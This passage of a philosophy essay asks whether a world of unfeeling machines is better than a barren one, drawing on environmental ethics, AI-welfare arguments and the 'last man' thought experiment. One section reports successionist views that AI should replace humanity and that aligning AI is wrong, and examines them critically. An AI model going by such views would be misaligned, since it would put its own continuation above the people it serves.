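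Floridi replies that the worth of a mere informational entity is minimal and that other considerations can always override it. Deleting a virus, for example, destroys a little value but protects much more. This makes the theory possible to live by, but it does not explain why the minimum is above zero. The philosopher Scott Davison, who argues that everything that exists may have intrinsic value, relies partly on the lack of any clear line between things that have it and things that don't. But some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and some things could likewise lack intrinsic value even though there is no clear line.

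Owe and colleagues call theories of this kind "omnism". They raise the worry that if everything is equally valuable, nobody has a reason to prefer one state of the world to another, which would be close to nihilism. But they note that none of the omnists values everything equally. Floridi wants people to protect and expand the information in the universe, Davison thinks more complex objects have more value, and Mathews ranks things by their complexity and interconnectedness.

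These rankings matter more for judging the machine world than the claim that everything counts, because an omnist must also find some value in the barren world, which has canyons, dunes and weather. Owe and colleagues mention that Rolston valued mountains, rivers and volcanoes for having a story and a creativity of their own. A defender of the machine world therefore has to show that the machines add more value than they destroy when they quarry the mountains for metal and silicon.

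She has no obvious way to measure this. One formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a thing exactly. It is highest for random data, because no program much shorter than the data can reproduce it. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader advises extreme scepticism about any formula that ranks a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix highest. Floridi avoids that result because what he calls entropy is not a physical quantity. But then somebody has to judge whether replacing a canyon with a server hall impoverishes or enriches the world, and information ethics gives little guidance on that.

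### Diversity and other goods of artefacts

Diversity is a more modest candidate for value than existence, and people already value it in nature. In their survey, Owe and colleagues classify it under object-based theories, along with headings such as life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems and aesthetic quality. Object-based theories hold that certain things have value regardless of what anyone thinks of them, while subject-based theories derive value from the views of moral subjects, whatever those views are. Owe and colleagues look for natural and artificial versions of each theory.

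Some of these transfer to machines fairly easily. Writers on aesthetics have found aesthetic quality in industrial sites and even shopping centres. An artificial ecosystem might consist of interacting programs and the hardware and energy they depend on. Owe and colleagues think it may have the same value as a natural ecosystem if that value comes from the ecosystem's web of relationships and its creativity, but it does not if the value comes from humans having left the ecosystem alone.

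Diversity is greater when a group has more types of member, when the types differ more from each other, and perhaps when the numbers are more evenly balanced. A snail and a bat are more diverse than two snails, even snails of different kinds. The survey reports virtually no earlier work on whether diversity among artefacts has intrinsic value. The closest case it identifies is Joachim Boldt's 2013 discussion of whether people ought to create synthetic organisms to increase biodiversity. Boldt found no direct theoretical support for such a duty.

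They suggest two ways to extend existing theories. In 1982 Peter Miller proposed that, other things being equal, it is better for things to have richer potential and to realize it more fully. Many kinds of artefacts might be rich in this sense. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, like Mathews, valued natural diversity as part of nature's realization of itself. That idea might cover genetic algorithms, which solve problems by generating and varying many candidate solutions.

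Neither extension has much support yet. Owe and colleagues report that philosophers have found the arguments for the intrinsic value of biodiversity weak. They also describe a general objection, adapted from Sahotra Sarkar's point about wealth. Two rich people are better than one rich person and one poor one, although the second pair is more diverse. Similarly, two happy ants may be better than one happy ant and one miserable one. These cases suggest that diversity is welcome mainly among things that are already good. If no machine in the machine world has any value, variety among the machines may matter no more than variety among pebbles. Moore's principle of organic unities allows a valuable whole to have worthless parts, so machine diversity could still have value, but the principle doesn't show that it does.

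This part of the case for machines relies on the value of nature. Owe and colleagues reject the view that only humans have intrinsic value, take most of their material on nature from environmental ethics, and say they are applying its concepts to technology. Any theory that values diversity for its own sake will also value mindless life, with its vast number of plants, fungi and microbes, and may well rank it above a planet of standardized server halls.

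### Beliefs and desires without experience

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini start from welfare rather than structure. In their paper "AI Wellbeing", they argue that some AI systems may have welfare even if they are not conscious. They concentrate on language agents, in which a language model works with a stored memory and with goals and plans written in ordinary words. Such an agent might record that it wants to open a shop, plan how to do it, and revise the plan when a supplier drops out. The argument runs roughly as follows:

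1. To have beliefs and desires is to have internal states that play the right part in guiding behaviour.
2. Language agents have states of this kind.
3. On several leading theories, a life goes well if its owner gets what it wants, or if it contains goods such as knowledge and achievement.
4. Getting what one wants, knowing things and achieving things do not require experience.
5. So language agents can have welfare without experience.

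Feinberg denied that trees have interests because they lack the beliefs that desires require. If non-conscious machines have beliefs and desires, they pass the part of his test that trees fail. This is a better argument that machines have interests than any comparison with plants. Feinberg would probably have objected that he meant conscious wishes, but he would have needed a further argument to show that only conscious wishes count.

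The third step implies that future machines could have a great deal of value. Owe and colleagues point out that advanced AI could far outperform humans in knowledge or achievement. They also warn that if a list of goods includes functioning well or perfecting one's nature, even the simplest tools might qualify, since they have functions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's version excludes hammers, because a hammer has no representation of what it is for.

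François Kammerer, a philosopher of mind, supports the same conclusion in a different way, by arguing against the importance of experience. In a 2022 paper he argued that if materialism about the mind is true, phenomenal consciousness (experience) probably has no special moral significance. Leonard Dung replied with a defence of sentientism about both value and moral status. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer answered that Dung's defence has three flaws and that his own conclusion stands. If Kammerer is right, sentientists lose their main reason for dismissing the machine world, but it does not follow that machines matter. Someone who gives up experience as the basis of value still needs another basis, and desire is only one candidate.

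A common reply is that nothing is at stake for a being that has desires but no feelings. A woman whose hopes fail is disappointed, or at least has a life that she experiences and cares about, whereas when a non-conscious program fails to reach its goal, one part of its memory no longer matches another and nobody minds. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, supports this reply with the example of someone who could live many extra years in a condition like a sleepwalker's, completely unaware of what they were doing. They would acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly or finish an ambitious novel that nobody, including them, would ever consciously read. Erler thinks that few people would want to continue their lives in this way.

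He is probably right. The alternative in his example is death, so people who decline the extra years seem to think those years are little or no better than nothing. But the example may have two problems. Real sleepwalkers are confused and clumsy, so it takes some effort to imagine one who plans a novel and rewrites the weak chapters. The choice is also about what would be good for the chooser, and a person could see no benefit to herself in the sleepwalking years but still think it good that the novel exists.

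Erler's second example avoids this gap. He imagines a world of powerful, non-conscious systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. The systems take science, culture and even morality to ever greater heights, with no conscious observer to notice. He asks whether there is "really much value" in such a world, and doubts that the existence of such systems would have *significant* value, either for themselves or in itself. His doubt is important because this example is close to the machine world at its most impressive. But it is compatible with the systems having a small amount of value, which would be enough to make the machine world better than the barren one.

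Views that value satisfied desires also have trouble with trivial ones. Software is easy to copy, so the machines could fill their planet with tiny programs that each want only a certain number to stay the same. If every satisfied desire adds value, that planet would have enormous value. Desire theories of human welfare face similar cases, such as a man who wants only to count blades of grass, but he, unlike the programs, feels satisfied when he has counted them. To exclude the programs, defenders of agency need to say which desires count without appealing to feelings. They might require that a desire fit into a large system of plans and beliefs, as the desires of language agents sometimes do.

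People's intuitions cannot easily settle this question, because every uncontroversial example of a being whose desires matter also has feelings. The familiar cases therefore fit both the sentientist assumption that these beings matter morally because of their feelings and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that much of their moral importance comes from their desires.

Copying also raises a problem for subject-based theories. Some writers think that sufficiently capable AI systems could qualify as moral subjects, whose views about what is valuable would count. Owe and colleagues warn that copied systems could then outvote everyone else. In the machine world, only the systems' views would count, so any goal they all shared would be valuable under these theories.

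The appeal to agency gives no reason to value plants, fungi and microbes, which lack beliefs and desires of the kind Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe. Owe and colleagues cite some research that attributes learning, memory and communication to trees, perhaps through biochemical signals, but much more evidence would be needed to show that an oak believes anything. Someone who relied on agency alone would have to prefer the machine world to a planet of redwoods, and would value the redwoods no more than rock. Kammerer, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues from theories of mind and welfare rather than from the value of nature, so a person could accept the premises of either argument and think that the last man did nothing wrong to the trees.

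### People who would welcome AI as an heir

Journalists have recently begun to call some supporters of AI "successionists". The label spread with Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Samuel defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AI could become morally superior to us, so they consider it wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values, and they would hand over the world even if humanity went extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group who also want posthumans to replace our species, but as transformed versions of ourselves.

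Samuel's definition does not mention consciousness, and the people she discusses differ about it. One of them, the philosopher Eric Dietrich, proposes in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that people build a race of machines with only the good parts of human nature and then deliberately go extinct. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that it could destroy half of all species within a century. He also argues that evolution has given people dispositions to violence and discrimination that education cannot remove. The machines would carry on art and science, follow our best moral theories and let the rest of life live in peace.

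Dietrich states explicitly that his machines are conscious. One objection to his proposal is that machines with a purely scientific outlook would feel no awe, and so would create neither art nor profound science. Dietrich replies that they would find wonder in the unsolved problems of philosophy, including how their own consciousness could arise from matter. This reply depends on the machines being conscious, because a machine without experiences would have no such puzzle about itself. He also appeals to the good of other living things, which the machines are supposed to value as much as themselves. The machine world contains neither consciousness nor other living things, so much of his case does not apply to it.

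Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, is harder to place. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

- No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
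- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These reasons concern what will happen, and Sutton accepted that the outcome could be good or bad. He is optimistic because of how he sees the history of the universe, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed entities. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks designed minds will understand intelligence and be able to redesign it. He said people should be proud of starting this transition.

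Patel answered that not every great change is welcome, and contrasted the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik Revolution. A great stage can likewise be new, inevitable and important without being good. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) nevertheless moved quickly from calling AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development to concluding that people should welcome it bravely and proudly, as an adventure.

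In the discussion with Patel, Sutton did not require humanity's heirs to be conscious. He told a reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that humanity's understanding, its intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" can go on without biological humans. This suggests he expects the heirs to be conscious, though he did not say they have to be. His cosmic history seems to imply that the mindless living world is better than the barren one, since life is a later stage than rock. But he values stages largely for what they lead to, and the plants in the mindless living world never lead to anything that thinks.

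Daniel Faggella, who hosts a series of interviews on what should come after humanity, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". He treats the answer as open to debate, but in his talks he has named consciousness and a capacity for self-development as marks of worthiness. His interview with the British astronomer Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which makes stepping aside conditional on consciousness. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in succession and now rejects it, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks humans have a duty to create a superior species and then make way. According to Shapiro, Faggella wants to pass on "potentia", which Shapiro takes to be something like the spark of life. If that is right, moss has some of it, and a mindless living world would have value as an early stage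 of something greater.

Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Musk didn't mention consciousness, but a single sentence on social media is weak evidence of whether he would be content with successors that feel nothing.

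### Christiano on good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, asked in a 2018 essay when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI unaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Such an AI might be a moral patient, meaning a being that can suffer in a way that matters morally, or it might have preferences that we would consider it good to satisfy. He thought that these two properties are related in complex ways, and that people should care mostly about the second for the long-run future.

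On this view, an AI with no experiences could be a good successor. If it filled the universe with happy creatures, for example, it would have excellent preferences. But the machine world contains no happy creatures, because nobody in it ever has an experience. Its inhabitants' goals would have to be worth achieving even though success makes no difference to anyone's experience. Sentientists deny that such goals can be worth achieving. Christiano's distinction makes clear that a defender of the machine world has to argue that they can be, but it gives no argument for that claim.

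Christiano illustrated his question with a deliberately implausible way of building AI. Researchers simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then hand that civilization control of the real world. It would be unaligned with us but might deserve our goodwill, especially if it would have done the same for others. Readers will naturally imagine its members as people with feelings, so a favourable reaction is not evidence about machines without feelings. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a summary of his essay, reports that Christiano still concluded that aligned AI would be preferable.

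Matthew Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) suggests that low opinions of unaligned AI often come from the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. His informal Twitter poll made him think that this stereotype has a large influence. People who judge the machine world may well be picturing something equally dull. But Erler imagines a world of brilliant scientists and artists, and he still finds little to value there once he takes away their experiences.

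### Lavazza and Vilaça's intermediate value

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) give the most direct defence of non-conscious successors. Unlike Dietrich, they do not want humanity to disappear. They propose that if a slow catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, made extinction unavoidable, people should build humanoid robots that learn to reproduce the knowledge, character and habits of human beings. They borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot called Klara to take the place of her sick daughter.

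Lavazza and Vilaça hold that the presence of sentient beings is the primary source of value in the universe. They expect their robots to lack consciousness like ours, but think the robots would still preserve some of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy. The robots would continue human culture, and they could behave morally, as Klara does when she gives up part of her own body for the girl's sake. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide evolution towards new sentient beings. Lavazza and Vilaça describe the robots' value as a new kind, between merely instrumental value and the intrinsic value that perhaps only sentient beings can have.

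Erler wrote his two examples in reply to this proposal. He accepts that, if the proposal is right, people might be able to live on as robots that feel nothing. On one popular theory, a person survives as long as her mental states, such as memories, beliefs and desires, are continuous enough. Those states could continue in a robot if they are only patterns of information processing. Erler does not find these assumptions fully persuasive, and he doubts that such survival would be worth much anyway. He thinks the proposal works better as a case for building *conscious* successors.

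In their answer, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça concede that a "perfect zombie" that carried out its orders without consciousness or freedom would not preserve the value that human beings have. They now emphasize that the successors could create new forms of life able to become conscious, "and thus value in the full sense". They also suggest hybrid successors, part silicon and part lab-grown human brain tissue, which might have experiences themselves. They do not discuss the sleepwalker or the world of AlphaZeros.

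Most of the reasons Lavazza and Vilaça give for valuing non-conscious machines do not apply in the machine world. The machines there never produce anyone who has experiences, so they cannot bring value back in the full sense. Their moral behaviour is also difficult to interpret. Klara's sacrifice is admirable partly because there is a child who could suffer or recover. If one unfeeling robot gives up a component to another, whether it has done any good depends on whether the second robot can benefit, which is again the dispute about agency. The remaining reason is that the machines would preserve human culture, which may appeal to people who, like Stanley Benn, would regret the loss of great paintings after the last viewer had died.

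Lavazza and Vilaça think it is hard to dispute that life on Earth as a whole has intrinsic value. One reason they give is that everything else we might value depends on it, but this only shows that life is useful for producing valuable things. They also rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who uses "terrestrial life" as shorthand for the value associated with *sentient* life. A planet of moss has none of that value. At most, it would have the promise they see in their robots, with a head start because evolution there would not need to begin again from chemicals.

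## What people are judging when they condemn the last man

The argument from forests to machines depends on the premise that a forest nobody will ever see has value. Many people accept this premise because they are sure that the last man does wrong, but someone can condemn him for destroying a forest without thinking that the forest itself has value. They may be thinking of his character, the animals, or what dead people would have wanted. If such reasons explain the whole reaction, the last man case is no evidence that the mindless living world is better than the barren one, and a defender of the machine world cannot use it to argue that a world of machines has value.

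### From a wrong act to a valuable forest

The philosophers Peterson and Sandin (2013), in *The last man argument revisited*, question the step from the wrongness of the act to the value of nature. Kaarlaakso (2025), in *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi*, a Finnish thesis on the last man, reports their version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong for the last man to destroy nature deliberately.
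2. There is no other reason why the act is wrong.
3. If it is wrong to destroy a thing deliberately, and there is no other reason why this is wrong, then the thing has value that is not merely instrumental.
4. So nature has some value that is not merely instrumental.

Peterson and Sandin accept the third step, which they call the wrongness-value principle. The Routleys never stated it, but they needed something like it to get from a judgement about an act to a claim about value. Peterson and Sandin think the second step is the weak one, because the Routleys were too quick to assume that nothing else could make the act wrong.

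We can test a rival explanation by changing the story so that the explanation no longer applies, then asking whether the act still seems wrong. But an act can be wrong for several reasons at once, and the philosopher Thomas Hill thinks this is usually the case (*Finding Value in Nature*, 2006). Suppose the last man is malicious, deprives animals of their futures and destroys something valuable. If we removed any one of these reasons, the act would still seem wrong because of the others. To isolate the forest's value, we need a single story that excludes all the rival explanations.

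### The last man's character

*Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill 1983) gives the best-known version of the character explanation. Hill describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree. The man wanted more sun and less gardening, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill does not think that plants have rights or morally relevant interests, so he cannot object on their behalf. He asks instead what sort of person would do such a thing. He compares the man to a grandson who secretly spits on his grandmother's grave after years of pretended devotion. The spitting may harm nobody and violate no one's rights, but we still think badly of the grandson.

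Hill suggests that people who are indifferent to plants and landscapes often lack humility, a sense of beauty, or a willingness to accept themselves as natural creatures. He imagines a critic who loves hiking and photographing wildflowers but says that once no sentient creature is left alive, "we might as well blow up all plant life as well". Hill replies that people commonly come to cherish what they enjoy and want it to survive for its own sake, as they do with mementos. The critic lacks this tendency, and Hill suspects that people who lack it are also less grateful to other people.

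Hill concedes that the link with gratitude is not a logical one, that there may be exceptions, and that he has not shown the critic's attitude to be blameworthy. Altshuler (2013), in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, doubts that an attitude towards nature can be gratitude in the ordinary sense, because gratitude responds to what the other person intended and a forest has no intentions. For example, if John helps you move into a new flat, you will feel less grateful when you learn that he only wanted to get closer to your friend Jamie.

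The character explanation may also be backwards. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* compares it to saying that bullying is wrong because it makes you a bad person. Most of us would say that the bully is a bad person because of what he does to his victim. Likewise, if the last man's indifference to forests is a fault, this may be because forests deserve some care. Hill saw the problem in 1983, when he had his critic object that nobody can accuse him of lacking *proper* humility without first showing that plants matter. In 2006 Hill turned to a broader virtue, the readiness to appreciate what is good. He accepted that this virtue requires people to appreciate aspects of nature for their own sake only if they are valuable in that way. On this version, the last man's indifference is a fault only if the forest has value, so his character no longer offers a separate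 explanation.

People may be condemning the last man for a fault that has nothing to do with forests in particular. He may enjoy wrecking things, and Routley's phrase "lays about him" encourages this reading. The usual reply is the last people case, in which Routley also condemns people who act for the sake of food, employment or salvation. But Peterson and Sandin find that the act seems less clearly wrong as the motive improves. They count this against the thought experiment, because the man's motive makes no difference to what the forest is worth.

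However, a good motive can excuse someone without reducing the loss. A doctor who kills a patient by giving the wrong drug in good faith deserves less blame than a poisoner, even though the victim dies in both cases. The influence of motive therefore shows that people are judging the man, but not whether they are also judging the loss of the forest.

We can exclude character by leaving the man out. Suppose that humanity dies out peacefully and a comet later sterilizes the Earth. If this seems worse than the comet missing, nobody's character can be the reason. Hill wrote in 2006 that many of us would count it as a further misfortune if, after human beings disappeared, the Earth became "a lifeless, smouldering rock". But he added that this is no doubt largely, and for some people entirely, due to concern for animals.

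### Removing the animals

Even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life, so a sentientist can condemn the last man for the animals' sake alone. A version of the thought experiment meant to test the value of plants therefore has to leave animals out.

Kaarlaakso describes two cases from the early 1980s that do so. In Attfield's case, a nuclear war has killed every sentient being except one man, who will die within minutes. He can destroy all the natural materials used to make diamonds, and Attfield sees nothing wrong with that. Or he can cut down the last elm, which could otherwise save its species from extinction. Attfield stipulates that sentient life will never evolve from the elm, and he thinks most people will feel that felling it is wrong.

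This pair of cases is useful because the same man acts in both. If people objected only to wanton destruction, they should object equally to both acts. If felling the elm seems worse, some difference between the elm and the diamond must explain why. The difference might be that the elm has a good of its own, but it might also be that this elm is the last of its kind. Someone might mourn the species but not mind the felling of one elm among millions. These reactions also come from a philosopher who was arguing for the importance of trees.

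The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren imagined two viruses. One has escaped from a laboratory and will kill every animal within weeks. The other, still in the laboratory, would kill every plant, but so slowly that the last plant would outlive the last animal. If the second virus got out without anybody knowing, no sentient being would suffer, even from a guilty conscience. Warren asks why we should not release it. If it is better not to, then non-sentient nature seems to have more than instrumental value.

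Here a sentientist has an easy answer. Nobody gains anything by releasing the virus, so even a slight doubt that plants feel nothing, or that animals will never evolve again, is reason enough to leave it alone. The case is harder for the sentientist if releasing the virus brings a small benefit. Suppose the last person has a headache, and the only painkillers are in the same sealed cabinet as the virus, which will escape if she opens the door. Someone who is certain that a planet of plants is worth no more than bare rock should tell the last person to open it. Even then, someone who tells her to put up with the headache might be thinking of the many animals that could evolve one day, since a small chance of so much life can outweigh an hour's pain.

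### The wishes of the dead

Elliot's preference utilitarian condemns the last man because earlier people wanted forests to outlast them. Lamb points out in a note that the last man has a preference too. If he arranges for the destruction to begin shortly after his death, it will satisfy his desire even though he won't be there to enjoy it, and a preference utilitarian must count this in favour of the act. His wish presumably weighs less than the wishes of all those earlier people, but the result depends on how many of them there were and how much they cared.

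We can test how much the wishes of the dead matter by reversing them. Suppose everyone who ever lived thought forests were an untidy nuisance, and the last man poisons the forests to carry out humanity's unanimous wish. Someone who condemned him only for going against the wishes of the dead should now approve, so anyone who still objects must have another reason.

A distant planet raises the question less artificially, since people cannot have had wishes about a particular place that nobody had discovered. The Routleys remarked in 1980 that they could just as well have used people who arrive on a new planet and destroy its ecosystems. Peterson and Sandin find that destroying nature on another planet much like the Earth seems less wrong than destroying it here. They argue that if nature has value in itself, its distance from the last man should make no difference, so something else must be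 affecting our reaction. Attachment to our own planet is a plausible explanation. But we also feel less about a famine far away than about one nearby, and most of us do not conclude that the people starving there matter less.

Peterson and Sandin make a similar argument about time. The last man's act seems less wrong if nature is going to perish soon anyway, and they hold that how long it would have survived should not matter. This seems mistaken, because if a forest is valuable for as long as it exists, burning it a week before a comet strikes destroys far less value than burning it a million years before. Someone who believes in the forest's intrinsic value should therefore expect the act to seem less serious when little time remains. Kaarlaakso also notes that in some of these cases the last man has to act to save nature, whereas in Routley's case he has to act to destroy it. Many people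 think it is worse to cause a loss than to fail to prevent one, so this difference could also weaken the reaction.

### The reader as an observer

Altshuler raises a problem for all of these tests. Even if a thought experiment rules out future generations, readers may not be able to put them out of their minds when they react to it. The same is true of observers, since a reader who pictures an unseen forest is already looking at it in her imagination.

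One way to test this is to describe the same forest differently to two groups. One group could read about the light on the leaves, and the other could read a dry inventory of the forest's species, its biomass and the movement of nutrients through its soil. A large difference in how the groups judged the forest's destruction would suggest that people are responding to how they picture the forest. A weaker test would compare the forest with life that offers nothing to look at, such as bacteria in rock a mile below the surface of a dark planet. Most people would probably be less troubled by the loss of the bacteria, but bacteria are also simpler than trees, and a few kinds of microbe are less diverse than a whole forest, so it would be hard to tell which difference mattered.

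Altshuler also questions whether the reaction is a moral one. He says it can feel wrong to take an old car apart, and the feeling may persist even after we decide it is ridiculous. Defacing Picasso's *Guernica* would be objectionable too. If exterminating whales is wrong only in the way defacing a painting is, he thinks the argument either gives moral standing to far too many things or reduces the standing of whales to that of paintings. He adds that plenty of his students see nothing wrong in most versions of the last man case.

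### Whether people's reactions are evidence

Mannison thought such reactions could not settle the matter. In a passage Lamb quotes, he asks whether we are supposed to call people who do not share the intuition "morally immature", and what moral maturity could mean here except agreeing with us. He thought even a survey would not help, because we would still need to show that "one response rather than another is the right one". Hill has a related worry about Moore's test. People who love nature and people inclined to destroy it will probably disagree about whether a forest alone in the universe is good, and he calls intuition "a poor arbiter" of such a controversial question.

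Mannison is right that a majority can be wrong. But his own principle, that a world without valuers has no values, also needs support, and it is hard to see what could support it except that it seems true to him. Moral arguments have to start somewhere, and a widely shared judgement that does not change with irrelevant details is a better starting point than an unstable one. Experiments can help show which kind a given judgement is.

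Routley complained in 1973 that people feel no shame when they take what they can from the land and move on, and that nobody else is indignant about it. He was therefore relying on readers to condemn an imaginary man for the kind of thing they tolerated in real people.

### The Singapore experiment

Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022) report an experimental test in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*. They put a version of the last man case to 1,508 people in Singapore, chosen to match the population in age, gender, race, household income and region. Participants first rated their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Half concerned intrinsic value, such as "Sentient organisms are valuable in themselves, independent of anything else." The other half concerned relational value, the value that nature has because of people's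 special relationship with it, and included "I find spirituality in nature." Both halves included statements about nature as a whole, sentient organisms and non-sentient organisms.

Participants then read about a world war that had killed every human except one and left other living things unharmed. The survivor set a device to destroy all living things on Earth 1,000 months (about 83 years) later, and died soon afterwards. The device worked and left the Earth's non-living structure intact. In one version, humans before the war had depended on nature as they do today, while in the other they no longer did. Lan and colleagues reasoned that if people condemn the survivor because of humanity's relationship with nature, they should judge the survivor more harshly in the first version.

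Participants agreed about equally strongly that the act was wrong whether or not humans had depended on nature. Their average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 when humans had depended on it and 5.39 when they had not. This is weak evidence against the idea that people condemn the survivor for ingratitude towards the nature that had kept humans alive, because people who no longer depend on nature once did, and might still have reason to be grateful.

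Participants who agreed more strongly that humans fully depend on nature in real life also tended to judge the survivor more harshly. The link was about equally strong in both versions of the story, including the one in which humans had become independent of nature. We would expect this if Altshuler is right that readers carry their real beliefs into a story that rules those beliefs out. Alternatively, some people may be more inclined to agree with any statement favourable to nature.

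Lan and colleagues also compared how well the beliefs about value predicted the judgement that the act was wrong. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better.

| What the statements were about | AIC for intrinsic value | AIC for relational value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient organisms | 4381 | 4782 |
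| Non-sentient organisms | 4441 | 4774 |
| Nature as a whole | 4486 | 4719 |

Belief in the intrinsic value of sentient organisms was the strongest predictor, followed by belief in the intrinsic value of non-sentient organisms. Beliefs about relational value were much weaker predictors. Lan and colleagues infer that concern for animal welfare may strengthen people's sense of duty to conserve nature, whereas some environmental philosophers have seen the two as conflicting.

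The experiment cannot show that people condemn the survivor mainly for the sake of the animals. The device kills animals and plants together in both versions of the story, so no participant judged the destruction of plants alone. The results about beliefs are also only correlations, because the researchers could randomly assign people to a version of the story but not to a set of values.

The predictors are also hard to compare because Lan and colleagues tested each one in a separate model. People who think that animals are valuable in themselves probably tend to think the same about plants. If so, beliefs about plants could predict the judgement merely because they accompany beliefs about animals, or the other way round. A model that included both would help to show whether beliefs about plants add anything. Each pair of statements about intrinsic value also included one that people should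 consider protecting the things in question whether or not this benefits humans. Agreeing with that is close to saying that it is wrong to destroy them, so it is not surprising that these statements predicted the judgement so well.

The experiment also doesn't rule out the character explanation, because the story gives the survivor no motive and participants may have imagined a bad one. The experiment does suggest that environmental philosophers are not the only people who condemn the last man, although Lan and colleagues caution that people in other cultures may judge differently.

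### Switching off the machine world

Suppose the last person on Earth lives in the machine world. No other organisms survive, and the machines could keep running for millions of years after her death. Before she dies, she switches them all off permanently. If we think she does wrong, the rival explanations for condemning the last man are also available here, but they apply differently.

No animals die, and by stipulation the machines would never have experienced anything. Concern for sentient beings should therefore play no part in people's judgments, but it may be hard to keep out. Most people readily believe that a fern feels nothing, but they may find this harder to believe about a machine that talks, makes plans and asks the woman not to turn it off, even if they are told to assume it. If they condemn her, they may be worried that she has killed someone. Their reaction would then be weaker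 evidence for value without experience than a similar reaction to burning ferns.

Her character is hard to judge without knowing her reasons. If she switches the machines off because she can't bear anything outlasting her, she shows the self-importance that Hill describes. But leaving them on could also be self-important, if she wants them as a monument to her species. Hill's point about accepting ourselves as natural creatures gives her no reason to keep them running, since he associates a lack of that acceptance with replacing natural environments with artificial ones.

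His point about cherishing things fits better, because mementos are often artefacts. If the machines had fed and nursed the woman for forty years, it might seem cold of her to switch them off without a second thought. But people can feel the same way about Altshuler's old car without believing that the car makes the world better.

For a preference utilitarian, much depends on what people had wanted. The woman frustrates their wishes if most of them hoped that the machines would carry on after humanity, and fulfils them if most dreaded the idea. A preference utilitarian could therefore condemn the last man and praise the woman simply because most people had wanted the forests to survive and had not wanted the machines to. The machines' own goals might also count, but only if a preference can matter when its owner feels nothing, which sentientists deny.

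People might also excuse the woman too easily because they think of the machines as hers. Human beings built the machines, and she is the last human being, whereas few people would say that the last man owns the world's forests. Lamb quotes a passage in which Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, treats wrongful destruction as an offence against another person's use or enjoyment of a thing. Neither the last man nor the woman commits that offence, because no one else is left. But readers may decide that the woman can do as she likes with her own property before they consider whether the machine world has any value. Their indifference to what she does is therefore not good evidence that the machine world has no value.

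### An experiment with animals, plants, machines and rock

An experiment could separate most of these explanations if it changed what the survivor destroys and kept everything else the same. Researchers could use the Singapore story, including the delay of 1,000 months, and randomly assign each participant to one of four versions:

- The device destroys a living world that includes animals.
- The device destroys a world of plants, fungi and microbes in which no animals remain or will ever evolve.
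- The device destroys a world of self-maintaining machines that feel nothing.
- The device shatters the mountains and canyons of a world of bare rock.

The rock version would measure how much people object to pointless destruction as such. If they condemned destroying the plants no more than shattering the rock, concern for animals would probably explain most of the reaction to Routley's case. If they condemned destroying the plants much more, neither the animals nor the survivor's love of wrecking things could fully explain the reaction. The machine version would show whether people respond to machines more like plants or more like rock.

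The other explanations also need controls. Every version should give the survivor the same motive and state that earlier generations had no wishes about what would happen after them and that nobody owns what the device destroys. The descriptions should be equally dry, so that people don't favor the forest because it is described more attractively. Some participants in each group should read about a comet instead of a device and say whether the world is worse after it strikes. Nobody is to blame for a comet, so their answers would be about the outcome alone. The researchers should also ask everyone how likely it is that the plants or machines feel something, and check whether the results hold among people who accept that the plants and machines feel nothing.

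If people valued the plants well above the rock and the machines hardly at all, the next question would be why. Plants are alive, but they also differ from machines in their beauty and in having evolved without a designer. Researchers could test which of these differences matters by varying the machines. For example, they could describe some that engineers built for a purpose and others that developed over millions of years from simple self-copying devices without anyone directing them.

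## If plants have a good of their own, do machines?

Experiments could show whether people respond to machines more like plants or more like rock, but not whether either response is right. Biocentrists value plants because they think each plant has a good of its own. If machines have a good of their own for the same reason plants do, then biocentrists who think the mindless living world is better than the barren one should think the machine world is better than the barren one too. Few biocentrists would welcome this conclusion. *Consider the Xenobot*, a paper that reopens the question for intelligent machines, reports that environmental ethicists have almost unanimously denied that artefacts matter morally.

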